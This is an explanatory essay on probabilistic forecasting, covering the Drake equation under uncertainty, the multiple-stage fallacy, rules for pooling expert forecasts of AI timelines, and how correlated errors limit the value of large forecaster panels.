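In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox comes from using single best guesses for uncertain factors. In their first, invented example, the chance of a civilisation arising at any given star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain about 100 civilisations. If the chance at each star were known to be exactly one in a billion, the chance of an empty galaxy would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When they instead drew the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21.45% of the time.

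The average number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, because the means of independent factors multiply. That average comes largely from the minority of draws in which most factors are high. The median is only about 9, even though every factor has a median of 0.1, the same as its mean. A factor can be at most twice its best guess, but it can be a tenth or a hundredth of it, and a few low factors are enough to leave the galaxy with no civilisations. The product therefore has a long tail on the low side when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

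The real factors are much more uncertain than these. Sandberg and colleagues found published estimates of N from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them were above 100. To see how much uncertainty the literature implied, they repeatedly picked a published value at random for each of the seven factors and multiplied the values together. They then did the same with their own distributions, based on what scientists know about each factor.

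| | Factors drawn from published estimates | Factors drawn from the authors' distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of N | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median of N | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

The right-hand column shows both an average of 27 million civilisations and a better than even chance that there are no others in the galaxy. Both numbers are correct, but only the second is useful for judging whether finding nobody should surprise us. Accounting for the lack of any detection so far raised the chance that we are alone to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the observable universe, depending on the assumption about how much past searches would have revealed.

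Most of the uncertainty comes from one factor, the fraction of planets on which life appears. The authors gave the rate at which life begins a median of one event per habitable planet and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With every other factor fixed at the most optimistic published value, this uncertainty alone still gave a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Someone who thinks 50 orders of magnitude is excessive can use the results from published estimates, which do not depend on that choice. Those results support the conclusion about the galaxy better than the one about the universe, because the confidence interval is 27 to 52% for the galaxy's 30% and 0.2 to 20% for the universe's 10%.

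They also treated the factors as uncorrelated, although life could spread from one planet to others, or gamma-ray bursts could sterilise whole regions at once. They tested both possibilities and found only a modest effect, which is plausible when a single factor accounts for most of the spread. Correlation would matter much more in a product of several equally uncertain factors, because low values would tend to occur together.

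### Long chains of conditional probabilities

The fractions in the Drake equation are conditional, so the fraction for intelligence counts only planets that already have life. Forecasters use the same method for single events when they list the steps an event requires, give each a probability and multiply. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *The multiple stage fallacy* that this method tends to give an answer that is too low.

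His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the 2016 Republican presidential nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. The product is 1.6%. With two stages left, Silver's figures implied that Trump had a 25% chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial probability might have been reasonable, but objected to how Silver had reached it.

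Yudkowsky's main complaint, which jefftk (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, was that the probabilities have to be conditional. The probability that Trump passes the fifth stage should assume he has already passed the first four. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had kept relying on his initial view of Trump as a weak candidate, instead of imagining how he would see Trump after several successes.

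In a hypothetical example, a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the candidate is strong, in which case he has a 90% chance of passing each stage, and an 80% chance that he is weak, in which case he has a 40% chance. At the start, his chance of passing any given stage is 50% (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), and multiplying that across six stages gives 1.6%. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so the correct conditional chances rise from 50% for the first stage to 58, 68, 77, 83 and 87% for the next five. Their product is 11%. After four successes, her estimate of his chance of passing both remaining stages is 72%, close to the markets' estimate for Trump.

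The rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, however long the chain:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Defenders of the method therefore reply that the error comes from the numbers people put in. The example of three conditions, each with a median of 2030, supports this reply. With a correlation of 0.5, the second condition has a two-thirds chance of being met by 2030 if the first is, and the third has a three-quarters chance if both of the others are. The product ½ × ⅔ × ¾ is 25%, as before. A forecaster who used ½ for all three would get 12.5%.

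This reply is hard to put into practice, because the forecaster has to imagine a world that may seem unlikely, work out what else would be true in it, and then often write down a high probability. In an example from Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy*, a 75% chance of winning the nomination might require an 80% chance of gathering enough delegates and a 90% chance of surviving the convention after that. Someone who has read about overconfidence may hesitate to write 90%, and in a long chain such caution makes the final estimate much too low. If ten steps each have a conditional chance of 95%, the event has a 60% chance. If the forecaster lowers each step to 85%, the answer drops to 20%. The article adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

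Every step must also be necessary. If the event could happen without one of them, the product is the chance of only one route, and the forecaster still has to add the chances of the others. But listing more routes can raise the estimate as easily as listing more steps can lower it. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. If the routes share an obstacle, or the forecaster wrote 10% for some routes that are really very unlikely, the real chance is much lower.

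Silver's forecast is weak evidence that chains usually give probabilities that are too low, because it was a single event and Yudkowsky picked it after it had begun to look wrong. It does show how to catch the error. A forecaster can work out in advance what probability the chain implies after the first few steps succeed, and ask whether they would believe that number at that point.

When a forecast has a deadline, conditioning on the success of an earlier stage can also lower the probability of a later one. Two of the last section's exponential stages, one after the other, had a 40% chance of finishing within four years. Each alone has a 75% chance of taking less than four years, but multiplying those chances gives 56%, which is too high because the first stage uses up some of the time. If the first stage finishes before the deadline, the chance that the second also does is only 54%. A forecaster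 who conditions on an early stage succeeding has to weigh the evidence this gives about the pace of progress against the time the stage took.

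## Pooling several experts: what each rule does to the forecast

A composite forecast can also combine complete timelines from different people. The forecaster then needs a pooling rule to turn the experts' curves into one. With the same three experts, one rule can give an early date almost three times the probability that another does. The rules differ mainly in how they treat the experts' disagreement.

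### Four pooling rules

Let Fᵢ(t) be the probability expert i gives to the event happening by date t, and let Qᵢ(p) be the date at which that expert's curve reaches probability p. Each of the n experts has a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to one, so equal weights are each 1/n.

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities at each date:

F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + … + wₙFₙ(t).

Quantile averaging averages their dates at each probability:

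Q(p) = w₁Q₁(p) + w₂Q₂(p) + … + wₙQₙ(p).

Median aggregation takes the middle date instead of the average one:

Q(p) = median of Q₁(p), Q₂(p), …, Qₙ(p).

With an odd number of experts, taking the middle probability at each date gives the same curve.

The logarithmic pool works with the density fᵢ(t), which is the slope of each expert's curve. It multiplies the densities together, each raised to the power of its weight:

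f(t) = c × f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂ × … × fₙ(t)^wₙ,

where the constant c makes the total probability equal to one. For a yes-or-no event, this is the same as averaging the logarithms of the experts' odds.

The rules differ sharply when the event may never happen. Suppose three experts give "never" a 5%, a 10% and a 40% chance. The linear pool gives it 18% and median aggregation 10%, but quantile averaging gives it 40%, because the third expert has no date to average for any probability above 60%. With quantile averaging, a single expert in a hundred who thinks the event will probably never happen leaves the pooled forecast without a median date. The logarithmic pool's weakness is that it gives zero probability to a range of dates, or to "never", if even one expert does.

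Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives a mathematical argument for the linear pool. Of all possible curves, the pool is closest on average to the experts' curves if one measures distance with a "kernel score". Kernel scores are a family of accuracy measures that includes the Brier score for yes-or-no events and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for quantities such as dates. The logarithmic score, another common measure, is not a kernel score. With that score, the closest curve can be the linear pool or the logarithmic pool, depending on the direction in which one measures the distance, so the argument does not settle which rule to use.

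### Three experts in 2023

*AI Timelines* (Habryka, 2023) brought together three researchers who had each spent hundreds of hours on the subject and still disagreed widely. They were Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil of Epoch. One question was when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years (about 2027), Cotra's was 13 (about 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063).

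These numbers are out of date. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecasts later and then, in 2026, earlier again. Cotra had already revised her timelines before the dialogue. She said her biggest adjustment came from seeing large language models, plus some tinkering, as the default route to such systems. She had previously seen them as one of several possibilities.

The three researchers also drew curves, but Habryka warned that these were very rough, especially in the tails. The calculation here instead assumes that each expert's waiting time is lognormal, with a standard deviation of 1 in its natural logarithm. Each 80% interval then runs from about 0.28 to 3.6 times the median, which gives 1.1 to 14 years for Kokotajlo, 3.6 to 47 for Cotra and 11 to 144 for Erdil. All three experts have equal weight.

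| Pooling rule | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Chance within 5 years | Chance of taking over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.1 years | 12.8 years | 76 years | 26% | 17% |
| Quantile averaging | 5.3 years | 19 years | 68 years | 9% | 17% |
| Median aggregation | 3.6 years | 13 years | 47 years | 17% | 9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 3.5 years | 12.8 years | 46 years | 17% | 9% |

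The linear pool's median is the date at which the three probabilities average 50%. After 13 years, Kokotajlo's curve has reached 88%, Cotra's 50% and Erdil's 13%. The average is slightly over 50%, so the median comes just before 13 years. The interval is wide because the pool takes most of its early probability from Kokotajlo and most of its late probability from Erdil.

Median aggregation returns Cotra's curve, because her date is the middle one at every probability. It would return the same curve if Kokotajlo's median were one year and Erdil's were a thousand. This keeps a careless or extreme answer from distorting the result, but it also keeps real changes of mind from affecting it. If Kokotajlo had doubled his median to eight years, median aggregation would still have given 13 years, while the linear pool's median would have risen from 12.8 to 15.7 years and the quantile average from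 19 to 20.3.

Quantile averaging gives the latest median because an average of dates depends heavily on the latest one, and Erdil's 40 years is more than Kokotajlo's 4 and Cotra's 13 combined. The result also depends on the time scale, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one scale over the other. Averaging the logarithms of the waiting times and converting back gives a median of 12.8 years instead of 19, with the same interval as the logarithmic pool. The linear pool does not have this problem because it averages the probabilities by a given date, which are the same however time is measured.

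### When a panel has two camps

The three experts' curves overlap a good deal. With a more divided panel, the pooled median can fall in years that none of the experts thinks likely.

Suppose each expert in half of a panel forecasts the event with a bell curve centered on the start of 2030, with a standard deviation of two years. The other half use a curve centered on the start of 2060, with a standard deviation of five years. The median of the linear pool falls in the middle of 2038. Experts in the early half give less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that the event happens after that date, and those in the late half give the same chance that it happens before. The pool puts only 1.4% of its probability on the fifteen years from 2035 to 2050.

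That median is also unstable. In a panel of twenty, moving one member from the late camp to the early one lowers the median from 2038 to 2032, and moving one the other way raises it to 2053. Either move shifts only 5% of the weight, so the curve hardly changes.

The linear pool's curve has two peaks, one for each camp. Quantile averaging gives a single bell curve centred on the start of 2045, with a standard deviation of three and a half years. Its 80% interval runs from mid-2040 to mid-2049. The early camp gives that period almost no chance, and the late camp gives it less than 2%. The logarithmic pool is centred on early 2034, nearer the early camp because that camp is more confident. If the camps are equal in size, median aggregation gives the same curve as quantile averaging, provided the median is the midpoint of the two middle dates, as is usual. If the split is eleven to nine, it gives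 the larger camp's curve and ignores the other nine opinions.

### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, unless the forecasts are always identical or one of them has all the weight. Hora had proved in 2004 that a mixture of two different calibrated densities is uncalibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting had published a related result for yes-or-no events in 2010. The 2011 theorem covers any number of forecasters and also shows that the pool is too wide.

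The proof uses the PIT value, the probability a forecaster had given to the event happening by the date it did. The linear pool's curve is a weighted average of the experts' curves, so its PIT value is the same weighted average of their PIT values. A calibrated expert's PIT values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. An average of several quantities with this variance has a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated. Here that would mean the experts always got the same PIT value, which can't happen if their forecasts sometimes differ. The pool's PIT values therefore have a variance below 1/12 and cluster in the middle, so its intervals are too wide.

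With two experts and equal weights, the variance of the pool's PIT value is (1 + r)/24, where r is the correlation between the experts' PIT values. If r is 0.5, the variance is 1/16, which is three quarters of the 1/12 expected from a calibrated forecast. The more the experts' forecasts differ, the lower the correlation tends to be and the further the pool is from calibration.

Experts with different information know more together than any of them does alone, but averaging their probabilities (the linear pool) doesn't use this. Suppose two forecasters start from an even chance of some event and then see separate, independent pieces of evidence, each of which raises the chance to 70%. Someone who saw both would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at about 84%, while the linear pool stays at 70%.

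Krüger gives a numerical example with a continuous outcome. The outcome is the sum of three independent signals, each from a standard bell curve, plus noise whose variance is equally likely to be 1 or 2. Each of three forecasters knows the noise variance, sees one of the signals, and issues the correct distribution given that knowledge, so all three are calibrated. A calibrated forecast's average variance must match its average squared error.

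| Forecast | Average variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Linear pool of the three | 4.17 | 2.83 |
| Quantile averaging of the three | 3.5 | 2.83 |
| Someone who sees all three signals | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Pooling makes the forecast more accurate, so it should become narrower, but the linear pool becomes wider. The gain in accuracy and the increase in width are both 0.67, which is how much the three forecasters' central estimates vary around their average. Krüger proves that the two changes are equal for kernel scores generally. The pool is therefore underconfident by twice the forecasters' disagreement.

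Quantile averaging does better than the linear pool here because its variance is only 3.5, but that is still more than 2.83. Krüger also proves that quantile averaging fails auto-calibration, the strictest test of calibration.

An uncalibrated pool can still score better than the individual forecasters in it. In Krüger's simulation of this example, each forecaster had an average CRPS of about 1.05, where lower is better. The linear pool scored 0.96 and quantile averaging 0.95, though someone with all three signals would have scored 0.68. When one forecaster was about 30% more accurate than the other two, she scored 1.01 alone, which was better than the equally weighted linear pool's 1.09.

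### When the members are overconfident

The theorem assumes calibrated members, but real forecasters often give intervals that are too narrow, so a rule that widens the forecast can correct some of their error. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) report in *Forecast combinations* that Hora also demonstrated this benefit, and they think it partly explains why the linear pool works well in practice.

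Krüger's example shows how overconfident the members can be before each pool becomes too narrow. The pooled forecast has an average squared error of 2.83, and the linear pool adds 0.67 to its members' variance, so it would have the right variance if each member's variance were 2.17 instead of 3.5. The members' standard deviations would then be about 21% too small. Quantile averaging would have the right variance if they were 10% too small. If they were more than about 21% too small, both pools would be too narrow, but the linear pool would be closer to the right width.

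Pooling cannot correct overconfident experts who agree with one another. If three people give almost the same narrow curve, the linear pool will be almost the same curve. According to Wang and colleagues, whether a linear pool is too wide or too narrow depends on the number of forecasts, how overconfident they are, and how much their central estimates differ. They also describe a "trimmed" pool, which leaves out some experts before averaging. Leaving out those with the earliest and latest central dates narrows the pool, and leaving out those in the middle widens it. A forecaster with a long enough record can also recalibrate the pool against past outcomes.

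There is no such record for AI timelines, so the choice depends partly on whether one thinks people who forecast AGI understate their uncertainty. The linear pool's extra width is useful if they do, but it makes the pooled forecast less informative than it should be if their curves are already wide enough.

### Disagreement as uncertainty or as noise

The variance of a linear pool has two parts:

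σ² = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²,

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of each expert's distribution and μ is the pool's mean. The first sum is the uncertainty that the experts report and the second is their disagreement. For the three experts of 2023, measured in logarithms of years, the first part is 1 and the second is 0.88. Disagreement therefore contributes 47% of the variance.

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice between the rules depends on how one interprets this disagreement. A linear pool suits forecasts that represent alternative accounts of the future, each with probability wᵢ of being the true one. Quantile averaging suits forecasts that are all imperfect estimates of a single true distribution, so their differences are sampling error and should cancel.

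The 2023 dialogue contains disagreements of both sorts. Kokotajlo and Cotra both used a model that estimates how much computing power AGI would need and when that much will be available. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. It is reasonable to treat the two figures as noisy estimates of the same quantity and average them, but because Kokotajlo and Cotra shared a model, they count as fewer than two independent experts.

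Erdil gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back on researcher Tom Davidson's version of the model and think it had captured all or most of the relevant considerations. If the model was basically right, he expected to agree with Cotra, and if not, his timelines became much longer. With the spread assumed above, Cotra's curve reaches 87% after 40 years. For Erdil's overall chance to be 50% by then, he must put the chance at about 13% if the model is wrong. His curve is thus roughly a linear pool of two accounts of how AI will develop. Averaging his dates with Cotra's would produce a compromise that neither account supports.

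This favours the linear pool for AI timelines when experts disagree about which model is right, and quantile averaging when they agree on the model but disagree about its inputs. The scale problem and the difficulty with "never" are further reasons to be cautious about quantile averaging. Median aggregation makes most sense for a large panel with some careless or mistaken answers, especially when nobody can check which ones they are. The logarithmic pool suits a panel whose members each have good evidence for ruling out certain dates. It is a poor choice if an expert's near-zero probability may only be overconfidence, because it can pull the pooled probability close to zero whatever the other experts think.

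Disagreement can also mean that one forecaster knows something the others don't. Krüger pooled two kinds of forecast for US inflation, one based on a survey of professional forecasters and the other on a statistical model. For the current quarter, disagreement accounted for 7% of the pool's uncertainty on average, but 47% at the end of 2008 and 52% in the second quarter of 2020. Both times the survey pointed to lower inflation and was right, because its participants had more recent information about the financial crisis and the pandemic. Averaging away that difference would have discarded the most useful part of the forecast. The two sources disagreed much less about inflation a year ahead, even in those quarters, because recent news mattered less.

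### Comparisons from epidemics and frost

Epidemiologists have tested pooling rules on many more outcomes than AI forecasters can. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they set up "hubs" where separate teams submitted weekly forecasts in a common format. In *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) evaluated forecasts from thirteen teams over ten weeks at the end of 2020, using rules they had published in advance. Most of the teams' models were overconfident. One model's 95% intervals for German cases a week ahead contained the outcome in only two weeks out of ten. On almost every forecast date, at least two models also disagreed so sharply that their 95% intervals barely overlapped or did not overlap at all.

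The hub combined the models by either averaging their quantiles or taking the median of each quantile. The table gives each method's weighted interval score, which penalises wide intervals and outcomes that fall outside them, so lower is better.

| Forecast of weekly numbers | Quantile averaging | Median aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| German cases, one week ahead | 10,677 | 8,094 |
| German cases, two weeks ahead | 27,290 | 25,017 |
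| German deaths, one week ahead | 138 | 135 |
| German deaths, two weeks ahead | 174 | 216 |
| Polish cases, one week ahead | 8,320 | 8,862 |
| Polish cases, two weeks ahead | 23,598 | 24,620 |

Neither method was consistently better. Median aggregation did well for German cases, where some models were far off, while quantile averaging did better for Polish cases and for German deaths two weeks ahead. Both were still overconfident about cases two weeks ahead, with 95% intervals that contained only six or seven of nine outcomes. The comparison covered only ten weeks, and Bracher and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary.

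Shandross and colleagues report from other hubs that the linear pool tends to give intervals that are too wide in short-term forecasts. The COVID-19 hubs used median aggregation as their main method because it performed about as well as a weighted average and was less sensitive to changes in individual models' performance. For longer-term COVID-19 projections, a trimmed linear pool did best because the models were more overconfident at longer horizons. This fits the theory, since the pool's extra width helps most when the members' intervals are too narrow.

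AI timelines resemble the longer-term projections more than the weekly forecasts, which is some evidence for the linear pool. However, the comparison is loose because the longer-term projections looked only months ahead, and some of the panels had as few as four models.

Weather forecasting is a closer match in form, because meteorologists also forecast when an event will happen. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) forecast the first autumn day with an average temperature below freezing at 103 places in Norway and nearby areas, for each year from 1999 to 2018. They combined a seasonal forecast from 1 September, which ran to the end of December, with one from 30 September, which ran to mid-November. Some model runs ended without such a day, and they used methods from survival analysis to count these as "later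 than this date".

In simulated data where both sources were calibrated, the linear pool was too wide, as the theorem implies. It still beat both sources when they were about equally informative. But when one source was much better than the other and there were only twenty past years from which to estimate weights, pooling did worse than using the better source alone.

The linear pool did better on the real frost data. After the researchers corrected the weather models for known biases, it had the best score of any method, 0.0723 (lower is better). The seasonal forecast scored 0.0748, the more recent forecast 0.0854, and a forecast from past frost dates alone 0.0753. The pool also looked well calibrated by its PIT values. This is consistent with the theorem because the sources were not calibrated. The more recent forecast tended to put the frost too early and the seasonal one too late, so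 some of their errors cancelled.

More elaborate pools, with extra parameters to correct bias and width, scored about 0.076. Those parameters were estimated from only nineteen past years and probably fitted noise. With the uncorrected weather models, the order reversed, and the best elaborate pool scored 0.0745 against 0.0837 for the linear pool. A correction is therefore worth estimating if the inputs have large errors and there are enough past outcomes to reveal them. Cunen and colleagues did not test quantile averaging, so their study supports the linear pool over its own refinements but not over every alternative.

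The weights raise the same difficulty. The linear pool scored 0.0723 with estimated weights and 0.0747 with equal ones. But Wang and colleagues found that in most research on combining forecasts, a simple average is hard to beat because errors in estimating the weights cancel the gains. Equal weights are the natural starting point for a panel on AGI timelines, since there are no past arrivals of AGI from which to estimate weights.

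### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey of hundreds of researchers cannot collect a full probability curve from each of them, so it usually collects three numbers. The format of the question affects which pooling rules the analyst can use. If respondents give their probability for each of three fixed dates, the analyst can average the answers to get three points on the linear pool. If they give the dates by which they put the probability at 10%, 50% and 90%, the analyst can average the dates or take their medians. To get a linear pool from these dates, the analyst must first fit a curve to each person's answers and then average the curves.

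Fitting a curve adds information that the respondent did not supply. Suppose someone answers 10, 20 and 50 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI. A lognormal curve through the first and last answers has a median of 22.4 years, not 20, because a curve with two adjustable numbers cannot in general pass through three points. It gives a chance of just under 1% within five years, while a straight line from zero today to 10% in ten years gives 5%. Both figures are consistent with the respondent's answers. Fitted curves are therefore most reliable between the 10% and 90% answers, and a pooled chance of AGI in the next few years may depend mostly on the analyst's choice of curve.

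*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) shows how far the aggregation rule can move the result. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The forecasts are long out of date, but the survey still lets us compare the mean and the median of the same answers.

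| Chance that such a system exists | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 |

The middle column shows median aggregation and the right-hand column shows quantile averaging. Quantile averaging makes the median forecast 41 years later and widens the 80% interval from 53 years to 147. The mean is later because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012. If one of the 163 people who gave a date for the 50% question changed their answer from 2040 to 5000, the mean answer would become 18 years later, while the median answer would barely move.

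Neither column gives the linear pool, and the table doesn't contain enough information to calculate it. About half the respondents gave at least a 50% chance by 2040 and the other half gave at most 50%, so their average probability for that date could be anywhere from about 25% to 75%.

Both columns also leave out everyone who answered "never", which was seven people (4%) for the 50% question and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% question. These answers can be included in the median by counting them as later than any date. This makes little difference for the 50% question, but it would move the median for the 90% question to the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which is probably some years after 2075.

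A survey that counts every response equally also weights groups of experts by how many of their members reply, even if no one chose those weights. Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence had a 65% response rate and gave 72 of the 170 responses, or 42% of the weight. The hundred most-cited AI authors gave only 29, or 17%. The conference group's median for the 50% question was 2040, the same as the overall result, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050.

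The wording of the question can matter as much as the pooling rule. Müller and Bostrom reproduce several questions from a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research. When the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, 19% of respondents expected it within fifty years and 41% answered "never". When they asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, 49% expected it within fifty years and 21% answered "never". The second question is only about knowing enough to build such a machine, but a journalist could easily report both results as forecasts of human-level AI.

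A survey at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence found a similar effect with three milestones. The date for a 50% chance was 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test, in which a machine must be mistaken for a human in conversation, and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The same 21 people gave all three dates, so the fifteen-year range comes entirely from the choice of milestone.

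## Correlated errors: why many forecasts can count as few

Müller and Bostrom's survey had 170 responses but fewer than 170 independent pieces of evidence, and 72 of the responses came from people at the same two conferences. When people who have read the same papers make the same mistake, averaging their dates does not remove it. A large panel can then be worth little more than one or two independent forecasters, and nobody can tell this from the dates alone.

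### Shared and individual error

Suppose each of n forecasters names a date for an event. The error of forecaster i is the forecast date minus the true date, and it has two parts:

eᵢ = b + uᵢ.

All forecasters share the error component b, and uᵢ is the individual component of forecaster i's error. Assume that both components average zero over many questions and that the individual components are unrelated to b and to one another. If each forecaster's error has variance σ² and a fraction ρ of that variance comes from b, then b has variance ρσ² and each uᵢ has variance (1 − ρ)σ². The fraction ρ is also the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, because b is the only component they share.

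The error of the average forecast is b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n. Averaging divides the variance of the individual part by n but does nothing to b, so the variance of the average is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of σ = 10 years and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ = 0.5, the error of the average of ten forecasts has a standard deviation of 7.4 years. Averaging 100 forecasts reduces this only to 7.1 years, and no number of forecasts can reduce it below 7.07.

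The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective number of forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, this rises towards 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
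| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice, makes a hundred forecasters worth about nine.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much a decision maker learns from sources whose errors are correlated and follow a joint normal distribution. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* explains, they calculated how uncertain the decision maker remains after hearing a group of equally correlated experts, then solved for the number of independent experts who would leave the same uncertainty. They described the upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explained the result geometrically and described what one more correlated expert usually adds as "very little".

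In a real panel, some pairs of forecasters are more alike than others. If all are equally accurate and have equal weight, the formulas still hold exactly with ρ as the average correlation over all pairs. But equal weights may no longer be the best choice. Suppose the panel of a hundred, with its error of 7.1 years, adds a forecaster who is as accurate as the rest but whose errors are unrelated to theirs. If she has the same weight as everyone else, the error of the average falls to 7.0 years. If she gets a third of the total weight, it falls to 5.8 years, which is lower than any number of additional ordinary members could bring it. But it is hard to know whether her errors really are unrelated to the others'.

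### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of correlated errors is shared data. *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses experts whose opinions depend on one another for this reason. If two forecasters extrapolate METR's measurements of time horizons, and METR's tasks are easier for AI systems than real work is, both will forecast AGI too early, even if they fitted their curves separately.

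People who learned the same methods tend to leave out the same things, so their errors are also correlated. Kokotajlo and Cotra reached different dates in 2023 from the same model of computing power, so a mistake in that model's structure would have affected both. Climate models share parts of their computer code, so one coding error can affect several of them.

Forecasters also read one another. The effect on human experts is hard to measure because nobody knows what they would have thought in isolation, but language models can be tested before and after they see one another's answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 freely downloadable models on Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that one can only estimate. Each team consisted of copies of the same model. Each copy answered alone, then saw the others'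 answers and revised its own twice. In teams of five, disagreement fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five copies ended up with the same number on half or more of the questions. The variance of the error that all copies of a model shared on a question hardly changed, with a median fall of 0.9%.

A second experiment with the same models let each copy revise its answer without seeing the others' answers. Accuracy on the main set of questions improved by at least as much as it did with discussion, but disagreement roughly doubled. The small gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from having another try, while the consensus came from seeing the others' answers. A panel that discusses its forecasts before submitting them may likewise look more certain without becoming more accurate. Human experts can, however, bring each other new facts, which copies of one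 model cannot.

A shared blind spot is harder to find because no one on the panel mentions it. If every member forecasts as though governments will leave AI development alone, and governments then restrict it, all the forecasts will be too early.

Forecasters can share an error even when none of them made a mistake. For example, if a war destroyed most of the world's advanced chip factories, AGI would probably arrive later than even very good forecasters had expected. Such unpredictable events contribute to b, so some correlation between forecasters' errors is unavoidable, and a high measured correlation does not by itself prove that they reasoned alike.

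### Why disagreement does not reveal shared error

An analyst usually has the panel's dates long before the event. The difference between two members' dates is

eᵢ − eⱼ = uᵢ − uⱼ,

because b cancels. The spread of the dates around their average therefore estimates σ²(1 − ρ), the variance of the individual part, and contains no information about the shared part. With σ = 10 years, a large panel would look like this:

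| Correlation of errors | Spread among forecasters | Error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | close to 0 |
| 0.2 | 8.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 0.5 | 7.1 years | 7.1 years |
| 0.8 | 4.5 years | 8.9 years |
| 0.95 | 2.2 years | 9.7 years |

If individual accuracy stays the same, the panels that agree most have the least accurate averages. In a large panel, the spread of the forecasts matches the typical error of their average only when the correlation is 0.5, so an analyst who sees a spread of 7 years cannot infer an error of 7 years. That spread could come from forecasters with typical errors of 7 years and no correlation, in which case the average would be almost exact. It could also come from errors of 10 years with a correlation of 0.5, or of 22 years with a correlation of 0.9, and then the average would typically be off by 7 or 21 years, respectively.

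Agreement can still be a good sign, since experts who all have strong evidence will agree, but we need outcomes to tell whether that is why they agree. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined expert panels on questions with known answers and found that agreement among the experts did not predict the panel's performance. The experts' medians showed only modest dependence in how close they came to the truth, and their 90% ranges showed much less in whether they contained it. Correlation also varies between fields, so we can't simply apply a value measured for epidemics or elections to AI timelines.

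The arrival of AGI can give us only one observation of the error that forecasts share, and only one test of their calibration. The best measurements of ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, therefore come from fields where forecasters answer hundreds of separate questions.

### When a pool is too wide and when it is too narrow

This is consistent with the theorem from the last section, that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide, because a calibrated forecaster's stated range already covers the shared error. If the forecaster is typically wrong by 10 years, for whatever reason, the stated standard deviation is 10 years. The linear pool then adds the panel's disagreement to that range. With a large panel and a correlation of 0.5, the pool's variance is 100 + 50 = 150, for a standard deviation of 12.2 years, while the average date has a typical error of only 7.1 years.

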